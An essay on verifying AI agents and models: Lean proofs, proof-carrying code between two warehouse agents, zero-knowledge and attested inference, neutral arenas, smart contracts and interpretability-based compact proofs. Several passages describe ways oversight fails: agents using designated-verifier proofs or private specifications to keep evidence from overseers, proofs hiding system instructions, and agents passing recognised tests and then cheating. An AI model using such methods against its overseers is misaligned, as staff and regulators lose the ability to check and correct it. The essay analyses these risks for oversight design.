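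Some mathematicians worried about bugs in the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem until 2005, when Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of about 60,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. The new proof dealt with the doubts about correctness but did much less to help people understand why the theorem is true, since it still depends on hundreds of cases that all work out for no obvious reason.

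Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a much longer proof in 2016. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They asked whether someone could colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a laptop can quickly check a colouring that works. It is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825, and to prove this a program had to rule out every possible colouring. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes. At one character per byte, a person reading 1,500 characters a minute without a break would need about 250,000 years to finish it. A program has checked the proof, but it doesn't show why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

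The Lean code behind the results on DUPOC is long for a different reason. About 96,000 of its 159,000 lines, or 60%, support a single step, the proof that the formal system can verify its own proofs with limited resources. Earlier work had assumed that the resources needed grow in proportion to the length of the proof. The Lean proof shows only that they grow no faster than the sixteenth power of the length, but this is enough for two DUPOCs to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, in about two months.

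A reader doesn't have to trust what the agents wrote, only Lean, ten definitions, and an existing library of formal logic. The definitions specify such things as how to measure the length of a proof and what it means for a program to play an action. They are far easier to read than 159,000 lines, but judging them still takes expertise. For example, the definition of length counts every symbol as one, so swapping "cooperate" and "cheat" throughout a proof doesn't change its length. The argument that DUPOC cheats CUPOD relies on this, and a logician who measured length differently might need another argument.

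### Correct proofs that teach people little

AI systems now produce proofs of this kind in large numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians thought the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his research, said that the paper "is not written for humans", though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

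On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others.

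For the results without a Lean proof, readers have only the written argument. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its writer found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The complaint is common. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October criticised AI companies for publishing almost impenetrable papers and withholding details, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had claimed a result on another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists was convinced that it was correct.

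Even when a paper has a Lean proof, the two may not contain the same argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factored version equals −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted that proof, although the original argument was wrong.

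Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. To control a certain function and its derivatives up to some order, the paper uses four additional derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it proves less. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The group doesn't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two separate proofs.

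Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a method that works on every text, but people can still compare one paper with its code. When the researchers raised their concern about the derivatives with GPT-6 Astra, it pointed out the mismatch in under four minutes.

An overseer could run into the same problem. Suppose A's agent sends the staff a checked proof that it will keep to the agreed terms, along with a plain-English explanation of how the agent works. The kernel has checked only the proof, so the staff could know for certain that the terms hold and still be wrong about how the agent works.

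### Whether an unread proof gives knowledge

Philosophers began arguing about unreadable proofs soon after the four-colour theorem was proved. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can follow it from beginning to end. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of Appel and Haken's work. He thought accepting the theorem therefore meant changing what counts as a proof, because mathematicians were now relying on what amounted to an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko imagined Martians who admire a mathematician called Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought appealing to a computer had the same form, though there is better evidence that computers are reliable.

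Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this is not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, a computer is just another means of checking. In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that the four-colour proof introduced no new kind of evidence, because mathematicians had long relied on calculations they trusted. Proofs written by people can also be too long for most readers. Klainerman (2026) mentions in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the proof of the stability of black holes, on which he worked, runs to well over 2,000 pages.

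The replies seem right about whether the theorem is true, but they don't refute Tymoczko's point that confidence in it depends partly on facts about machines. Proof assistants have made his comparison with Simon less apt, because anyone who doubts a Lean proof can write another kernel and recheck the proof, while the Martians have to trust Simon. Being able to recheck the proof is enough for B's agent, which only needs to establish whether A's program will release the stock.

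In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He held that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics.

Klainerman illustrates the difference with two results from the nineteenth century. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois later showed that whether a particular equation can be solved this way depends on the symmetries of its solutions. His theory explains, for example, why *x*⁵ = 2 can be solved with roots although many other equations of degree five can't. Klainerman says that Abel's original proof is now essentially forgotten, while Galois's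 ideas transformed algebra.

An overseer needs an explanation closer to Galois's theory, because she has to anticipate what an agent will do in situations that nobody listed when writing the theorem. Klainerman is willing to let machines do more of the technical work, as long as people keep looking for the ideas behind it. A checked proof may help, because once people know that a statement is true, they know that an explanation is worth looking for, even if the proof doesn't provide one.

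### What is left for people to read

People who can't follow a proof can still read its specification, the precise statement it proves, and they can inspect or replace the checker. This can give them quite strong assurance, but that assurance depends heavily on a short specification being right.

Suppose the two agents agree on this specification: whenever B requests up to 100 pallets and A has that many in stock, A's agent releases them within a day. A's agent sends its program with a proof several million lines long, and the kernel accepts the proof. (This assumes that somebody can prove such things about the agent, which is much harder if it is a neural network. Some cryptographic proofs would let A keep the program secret.) A manager at A reads the specification, understands every word and approves it.

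On Monday morning A has 500 pallets. B sends five requests for 100 pallets each, and by evening A has none left. On Tuesday A's regular customers order 300 pallets, and A can't supply any of them. The proof is valid, and the program met its specification. But the specification doesn't limit total lending or mention A's customers, because B's agent had no reason to ask for either and the manager didn't notice they were missing.

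She could add a clause that no loan may take the stock below 300 pallets, and weaken the promise to match. A would then have granted two of the five requests and filled all of Tuesday's orders. But B could now count on only 200 pallets on a day like Monday, down from 500, so it may want something in return or lose interest in the deal. So a clause that protects the overseer can make the guarantee less valuable to the peer.

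A clause can also be worded wrongly. Suppose the manager had instead capped each loan at a fifth of the stock on hand, and a programmer had written this in Lean as "loan ÷ stock is at most 0.2". If the stock on hand is zero and a lorry with 400 pallets is due that afternoon, A's agent could promise B all 400 without breaking the rule, because Lean's library counts 400 ÷ 0 as 0. The rule would have forbidden the loan if the programmer had written "loan is at most 0.2 × stock". The manager would probably think the two versions meant the same thing. Levine describes the same kind of failure, in which a hypothetical AI tool for proving inequalities gives a mathematician a correct proof of a weaker statement than the one intended.

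A manager could look for such gaps by asking a person or an AI system for the worst program that still satisfies the specification. Either would soon find one that empties the warehouse, just as it is easy to see that Necula's policy allows a sum function that always returns zero. This wouldn't guarantee that the specification was complete, but it would let her judge specific bad examples for herself instead of having to guess what is missing.

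It also matters who writes the specification. In proof-carrying code the receiver sets the policy, so a policy written by B's agent protects B. A's staff can also protect themselves by publishing their own policy and refusing to run any new version of their agent that arrives without a proof that it complies.

A's staff would have to be able to read the policy, but two agents making a deal don't need it to be readable. The agents could agree on a specification thousands of lines long, written in terms of their own internal variables, and a kernel would check a proof against it as readily as against a single sentence. A's staff could confirm that the proof was valid without knowing what it proved. To avoid this, they would have to insist on a specification written in terms they use themselves, such as pallets, prices and customers, and accept that B's agent might have preferred another one.

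## Verification that hides the system being verified

Proof-carrying code requires A to hand over its program, because B's agent has to build the formula from the program before it can check the proof. A has good reasons to refuse, since B could copy the program, which may be the most valuable thing A owns, or study it for weaknesses. For example, if the code shows that A's agent never turns down a request marked "urgent", B can mark every request urgent.

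Companies that sell access to AI models face the same problem. *zkComposer* (2026) notes that if a company revealed its model's weights, a customer could verify an answer by rerunning the model. But the customer would then have the model and could pass it on to others.

A could instead let B confirm something about the program without seeing it, by using a cryptographic proof, a secure chip or a neutral go-between.

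### Proving that a committed model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces its reader that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. For AI models, the usual claim is that a particular model produced a particular answer. *NanoZK* (2026) describes one way to prove it:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short fingerprint of the weights. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the weights, or find a second model that matches it.
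2. The company runs the model on a request and records a fingerprint of the numbers that pass from each layer to the next.
3. For each layer, it produces a proof that the committed weights turn the numbers behind one fingerprint into the numbers behind the next.
4. The customer compares the commitment with the one announced for that model, checks every layer's proof, and accepts the answer only if all of them pass.

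The checking is quick because the customer tests the calculation at random points instead of repeating it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses sumcheck, a method from the early 1990s, for this. Suppose A has committed to four numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and wants to convince B that they add up to 10. A labels each number with two coordinates, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and finds the simple formula that fits, *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* − 2*y*.

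1. A adds the formula up over both values of *y* and sends B the result, 4 + 2*x*. B checks that the values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10. B then picks a random number, say 5, and gets 4 + 2 × 5 = 14. A now has to show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 14.
2. A sends *f*(5, *y*) = 8 − 2*y*. B checks that 8 + 6 = 14, picks another random number, say 7, and gets 8 − 14 = −6.
3. A uses its commitment to prove that *f*(5, 7) really is −6.

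If A had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a different line in step 1, one whose two values add up to 11. Two different lines cross at most once, so A's false line gives the wrong value unless B picks the crossing point. This is very unlikely because Solberg draws the random numbers from a set of about 2^124. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 600 billion terms takes only about 40 rounds. Solberg's proof for a text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) involves about 600 billion committed values.

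A can also produce the proof without B by calculating the "random" numbers from a cryptographic hash of everything sent so far, whose output A can't control. Anyone can then check the proof later.

B learns a little from the exchange, for instance that *f*(5, 7) is −6. Solberg's system doesn't hide such values, and Solberg estimates that they would reveal a secret model after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. A zero-knowledge system mixes in random numbers so that what B sees would look the same whatever the secret values were.

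### How large a model, and how long it takes

According to the survey in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a system called zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes in 2024, and the later zkPyTorch took 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. Even small models could take minutes to prove in 2025. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports 599 seconds for GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, down from 3,601 seconds with the previous tool.

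The models became much larger in 2026. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds for the operations it covers when a 13-billion-parameter model processes 512 tokens. Solberg proved a complete run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, without zero knowledge. The largest model is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). That paper introduced a prototype called FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

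| System | Model | Run that the proof covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch, 2025 | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | One inference | 599 s |
| zkPyTorch, 2025 | Llama-3, 8 billion | One token | 150 s |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 130.6 s |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, in batches |

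Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, on Maverick: 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would be more than 5,000 times faster, though the times aren't strictly comparable because the researchers used different hardware and covered different amounts of the calculation. Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token.

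Proving a model's output takes much longer than generating it. *zkComposer* measured 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens with an earlier system, zkGPT, about 1,560 times the 94.55 milliseconds the model had needed to generate them. Solberg's ratio is 41 to 50, and Help Net Security gives 72 to 94 for FlashProve. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs, and put the cost orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability. FlashProve's overhead is lower than that suggests, but few companies would pay 70 times as much for every reply. They might pay it for an occasional audit or for a message that closes a deal.

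Proving only part of the run takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of a 70-billion-parameter model in which the proofs covered a sample of its layers. Swapping in a different model would change almost every layer, so a small sample would expose it. A subtler cheat might change only one layer. If a model has 80 layers and the check covers eight at random, it would catch that cheat one time in ten. With the warehouse payoffs, a check that passes every honest program has to catch one cheat in three, which would mean sampling 27 layers.

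noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* is more sceptical about the claims of a company called Attestable. It says it can prove runs of a 31-billion-parameter model, and Infobae gives its reported speed as 53 to 77 tokens a second. But Attestable hasn't released its code or named its proof system, so outsiders can't check its security claims. This is an odd position for a company that sells verification.

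### What the proof covers

Ordinary language models calculate with rounded decimals, and the result can change slightly with the hardware or the other requests in the same batch. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Solberg and the FlashProve team both replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Solberg's version picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's differs at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

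These small differences add up over a reply. If mismatches were independent and happened 6.8% of the time, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,100 tries. As this estimate suggests, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. An honest company that served its usual model would fail the check, so a failure wouldn't show that it had cheated. To get proofs that pass, the company has to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check.

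FlashProve also omits checks that a customer might assume it includes. By default, a proof checks one token, the most likely one to follow the preceding text. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a truncated reply passes as a complete one. Sable covers both. FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and it handles only 1,024 tokens of context, about two pages of text.

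Customers don't have to trust the company, but they do have to trust some cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's security in Lean and also wrote a slow checker in Lean. The fast checker for everyday use is written in C++ and has no such proof, although the two checkers agreed on every test. According to Help Net Security, the team won't promise that its paper, Lean statements and running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

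### Signed reports from secure hardware

Attestation uses a chip in place of most of this mathematics. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works. When a program starts on a suitable processor, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it. The program then runs in encrypted memory that the machine's operating system can't read or alter. B's agent receives the signed report, checks the signature, and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

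This doesn't need a whole-number version of the model, because the hardware runs the model as it is. B doesn't see the weights, and A doesn't have to produce a proof that takes a lot of computation.

B has to trust the manufacturer instead. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes NVIDIA's scheme, in which B follows a chain of five certificates that ends with NVIDIA's own. B then asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked, and gets the expected fingerprints of the chip's driver and firmware from another NVIDIA service. Two warehouses in the same country may accept this, but a party that thought NVIDIA, or a government with power over it, might take the other side would have little reason to believe the report.

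The hardware can also fail. *PAL*M* (2026), an attestation scheme for large models, assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as described and doesn't try to resist physical attacks, such as placing a device between the processor and its memory. Yet A's agent probably runs in A's building, where A's engineers can do that. The reference list of *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such technology, includes two 2026 papers on attacks of this kind, one of them "low-cost". An attacker may not need to open the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the root secret behind the signatures of an older generation of AMD server processors. The firms could reduce the physical risk by putting both agents in a data centre that neither controls.

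Attestation can also make oversight harder. The protection that keeps B out of the agent's memory also keeps out A's administrators. If the program writes no logs, A's staff may know exactly which program is running but be unable to see what it is doing. To see that, they would have to build logging into the program before it starts. B would notice, because the logging would change the program's fingerprint, and might object to A's staff reading its requests.

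### An arena that releases only the verdict

Firms A and B could instead submit their negotiating programs to a neutral arena, a third-party machine that runs the two against each other and announces only the outcome, such as "A lends 80 pallets until Friday". The arena then deletes both programs, and neither firm sees the other's code.

A could submit a short negotiator written for this one deal, perhaps in the style of DUPOC, and keep the agent that runs its warehouses private. Proponents see this as the arena's main advantage, because a firm whose agent is a huge, baffling neural network can still be represented by a simple program.

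Critics ask what would make anyone obey the verdict. A could submit an agreeable negotiator, win the loan, and then not send its own stock. Proponents accept that the scheme works only if the verdict binds both firms, and the disagreement is mostly about whether anything could bind very powerful AI systems that answer to no court. Enforcement is easier for two warehouses. In the payoffs given at the start, a firm gains 1 by cheating whatever the other does. If each firm leaves a deposit worth more than 1 with the arena and forfeits it by not delivering, a firm that cheats loses more than it gains. The arena would need a reliable way to learn whether the pallets arrived.

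Both firms also have to trust whoever runs the arena, because an operator who saw both programs could sell what it learned. Sun, Crapis and colleagues, in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, list weak privacy, weak integrity and self-interested mediators as problems with existing ways of making commitments. Running the arena on attested hardware would let both firms confirm what code it runs, but with the drawbacks already described.

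Even a single word of output can leak information. Suppose B's negotiator accepts any fee above a secret minimum, which is a whole number from 1 to 64. If A can enter the arena repeatedly, it can choose its offers so that each yes or no halves the remaining possibilities, and it will know B's minimum after six runs. The arena would have to limit how often each side can try.

A manager at firm A can read her own negotiator before submitting it, but afterwards she gets a verdict without the reasons for it. A competition regulator gets even less. Two firms could use an arena to fix prices as easily as to share stock, so a regulator would want the arena to keep a sealed record that a court could open.

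### Knowing which program ran

A proof of inference shows which program ran, but not whether it is good. If A commits to an agent that cheats, A can prove just as easily that the cheating agent wrote A's replies. A hardware report has the same limitation.

Knowing which program ran helps overseers once somebody has examined that program. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes an auditor who wants to know whether the model in use is the one that outside evaluators tested or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. If A's agent passed a safety review in June, A's staff could check in November that nobody had replaced it. Infobae mentions a similar use, in which regulators allow companies to serve only approved models.

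B's agent might get more from a single proof than the staff do. A could prove that its committed program, given B's request, output an order to release the stock. If that order is what moves the pallets, B has what it needs for this loan, though it learns nothing about how the program reached that output. A standing deal is harder because B needs assurance about every future request, and each of these proofs covers only one.

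Cryptographic proofs can establish more than identity. *Beyond Training* cites work by South and colleagues on proving how a secret model performs in an evaluation. B could send 1,000 test requests, and A could prove that its committed agent handled 980 of them properly. But an agent that recognised the tests could pass them and cheat later, just as it could without cryptography.

The proof may also hide what an overseer most wants to see. NanoZK's design can keep the request secret along with the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that also hide the company's standing instructions to the model and the model's unseen reasoning. A customer could then be sure that the advertised model had answered under some fixed instructions, without knowing whether the instructions included favouring the company's own products.

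### Who can check the proof

Anyone who has a Solberg or FlashProve proof, along with the commitment, the request and the reply, can verify the proof at any later time without the weights. FlashProve's check takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so A's staff could run it on an ordinary computer. An overseer who receives the file learns everything that B's agent learned from it.

A designated-verifier proof, by contrast, convinces only the reader it was made for. Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo introduced the idea in 1996. Suppose B has a secret key. Instead of proving "my program will keep the deal", A proves "either my program will keep the deal or I know B's key". B is confident that A doesn't know the key, so B concludes that the program will keep the deal. Nobody else can draw that conclusion from the proof, because B knows the key and could have made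 the proof itself, whatever A's program does.

A can have an innocent reason for this, such as wanting to convince B that it has 500 pallets in stock without giving B evidence to show to A's competitors. But two agents could use the same tool to keep evidence from their overseers. A regulator who obtained all their messages would find a proof that B could have forged. B's own staff would have the same problem if their agent had created the key and they couldn't tell how it had used it.

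Overseers could address this by requiring proofs that anyone can check, or by making A's agent produce a second proof with the overseer's key in place of B's. They have to set either rule before the agents make the deal, because a designated-verifier proof can't become a public one later.

### Code that everyone can run and not everyone can read

On blockchains, strangers rely on shared programs without trusting each other. A smart contract is a program that a blockchain's computers run exactly as submitted. A and B could put their deposits into one, with rules for paying them out. Sun and colleagues report that such devices already coordinate competing programs with millions to billions of dollars at stake.

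Everybody can see the code that a smart contract runs, but it is bytecode, a long string of low-level instructions. As *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) explains, bytecode is hard to inspect directly, so developers often publish their source code. Public websites then confirm that it matches the bytecode. Another program can simulate a contract from the bytecode alone, but most people need the source to understand it.

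*Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) found that 7,328 (15%) of the 50,000 Ethereum contracts that had received the most transactions since 2021 had no published source code. About 4% of those 7,328 also seemed to have deliberately scrambled bytecode. These contracts held more than $37 million as of 16 August 2025.

The share of contracts with published source is probably lower among less popular contracts. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* (2025) dropped 981 (64%) of the 1,524 contracts in an older research collection because no source was available. *SCDBench* (2026) also found that, after removing exact duplicates, the typical contract with published source was more than three times as long as the typical deployed contract. Neither figure is a share for the whole blockchain, but both suggest that the busiest contracts are unusually readable.

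Even published source can take work to understand. Developers often have users interact with a small contract and keep the business logic in another, so a reader has to find out which contracts call which. Developers also have a growing reason not to publish source, since attackers can feed it to AI systems that search for vulnerabilities. Withholding it is weak protection, because the bytecode stays public and AI tools are starting to translate it back into readable code.

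Ethereum has never required readable source code. Developers of the busiest contracts probably publish it because their users are people, or firms run by people, who hesitate to send money to code that nobody has read. If most users were AI agents that could analyse bytecode directly, developers would have less reason to publish, and the risk of attack would remain.

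## Whether a provable neural network is also an understandable one

Smart contract bytecode is usually compiled from source code that somebody wrote, but a neural network's weights have no similar source. If A's warehouse agent is a neural network, B's agent needs some other way to prove facts about it.

The easiest way to prove something about a neural network might be to work out how it does its job and base the proof on that. If so, an AI redesigned so that its peers could prove things about it would come with an explanation that its overseers could also read. This is probably the best reason to expect that legibility to other AIs would also bring legibility to people.

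### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on a task simple enough to analyse completely. Their networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. Each network is a transformer, the design behind current language models, with only one layer and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

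The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. This brute-force proof gives the exact value, but it can't be used on anything much bigger. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible inputs that are 100 tokens long.

To find a shorter proof, the researchers looked inside the networks. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, so a number five larger than the runner-up gets about 480 times as much. The network then copies the number it mostly attends to, which is nearly always the largest.

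Gross and colleagues used this in two steps:

1. They proved that if a network of this type is right on certain simpler inputs, it is also right on the full one. For the input 12, 50, 30, 7, it is enough to check inputs that end in 7 and contain only 50, 7 and 12, or only 50, 7 and 30. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary instead of the fourth power.
2. Attention depends almost entirely on how large a number is. The proof can therefore put all the numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst about them. The number of cases then grows with the square of the vocabulary.

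| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Step 1 only | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the quantities somebody would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about its structure. A lower number means the proof uses more of the explanation.

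Step 1 makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Step 2 makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks' accuracy doesn't change, but the shorter proof guarantees less of it.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs generally relied on a more detailed explanation. Proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A could therefore help B prove things about A's agent by training the agent to fit a known explanation. This would also give A's staff a more accurate explanation to read.

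The researchers learned less from the proofs than they had from the explanation. They found a few small things, such as that one part of the network hardly depends on the last number in the input, but they write that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Errors with no pattern to exploit

No explanation fits a trained network exactly. The mismatch looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that this noise has the worst possible effect.

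Suppose a network has ten stages, and the explanation predicts the output of each to within 10%. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the final result will typically be off by about a third. But without information about the errors, a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which could make the result up to 2.6 times the correct value (1.1¹⁰). Gross and colleagues had this problem with only three matrices. Each was close to a simple pattern, but the worst-case error for the three combined was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

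They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors don't add up. One alternative they suggest is to estimate the typical case instead of proving the worst one. That might be good enough for A's staff when they check for honest mistakes, but it protects B less well, because a cheating A could search for an unusual input on which the errors do add up.

### How far compact proofs have scaled

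The first networks had only attention, but most transformers also have layers of artificial neurons, which are harder to summarise because many of them switch off when their input is negative. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied such a layer in a network that adds numbers on a 59-hour clock, where 40 + 30 makes 11. They found that its 512 neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. This let them put an upper limit on the layer's error without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The limit was 48% to 70%, which is loose compared with the actual error of 3% to 5% but still useful, since a limit of 100% or more would guarantee nothing.

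Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to choose between explanations. Their networks receive two ways of rearranging five objects and have to output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. When Wu and colleagues turned one of these explanations into a proof, it guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. The proof from their own explanation ran in 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half of them.

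When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks didn't work the way the explanation claimed, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in their understanding. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four ways of explaining networks against standards from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising, partly because these reward explanations that are both accurate and simple. Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement study. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because the explanation might be right and the proof clumsy, as Wu and colleagues point out.

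All 100 networks had the same design and training, yet only about half were provable. So A could train several agents and use one that B can prove things about. In this experiment, that might even have improved performance, since one group of unprovable networks also did worse at the task.

People wrote each of these proofs by hand, which wouldn't work for a large model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the original model's internal numbers as a short list of active features. The method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single layer of neurons in a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, but not for the whole model.

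The main problem was that several features usually act on the same neuron at once. The proof follows the strongest feature and assumes the worst case for the rest, but the strongest accounted for only about 30% of the total. Penalising overlap during training raised this to 80%, while the crosscoder's errors grew by 20%. According to an AI judge, the features remained about as easy to label as before, so in this case changing a description to suit a proof did not make it harder for people to read.

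### Why short proofs have come with readable explanations

These studies are weaker evidence for a spillover than they seem. Their short proofs came with readable explanations partly because the researchers started from readable explanations. In the first three, people found an explanation they could follow and then wrote a proof based on it. The crosscoder study automated the search for an explanation, but it used a tool designed to produce features that people can label.

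The number of unexplained dimensions measures how much a proof leaves open, but not whether a person could follow the part it covers. An AI system that wrote proofs about another AI could use any regularity that made them shorter, including one that people have no concept for. Even the human-made explanations are hard to follow. For example, a warehouse manager would probably get little from learning that her AI agent adds by estimating the area under a curve.

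Still, the experiments show that a network with more structure is easier to prove things about. If an AI were redesigned to have more structure, people would have more to find when they looked inside it. Whether they could find it might depend on how much the structure resembles things they already know.

### Proving facts without an explanation

Other methods do not use an explanation of the network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked safety properties of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete in general, so the computation required by every known method grows explosively with the size of the problem in the worst case.

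Modern verifiers combine two techniques, bounding and case-splitting. Suppose a network receives one number, *x*, between −1 and 1, and has two neurons. The first outputs 2*x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts the second output from the first, and we want to prove that the result is never negative.

1. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the result is at least −1. This ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same *x*.
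2. A better method replaces each neuron with a straight line that is always below or above it. The first neuron is never less than *x*/2, and the second is never more than (*x* + 1)/2. Subtracting gives at least −1/2, whatever *x* is.
3. To finish, the verifier splits the problem in two. If *x* is negative, both neurons output 0 and so does the network. If *x* is zero or more, the result is 2*x* − *x*, which is *x*. The result is therefore never negative.

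α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, does this on graphics processors for far larger networks. CROWN is the straight-line method, α stands for the slopes that the program adjusts to get the tightest lines, and β for the quantities it uses to take account of each split. Every undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could require about 10^15. Good bounds let the verifier skip most of the splitting.

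Its developers say that it can handle image networks with millions of parameters. But most of these proofs are narrow, showing for example that the network would still recognise one particular photograph if every pixel changed slightly. Firm B would get little from a proof that A's agent accepts every request within 2% of last Tuesday's. Katz and colleagues could cover wide ranges of inputs because their aircraft networks had only five inputs. A lending network that took only quantity, date, price and stock as inputs might be similarly manageable, but an agent that read emails would not be.

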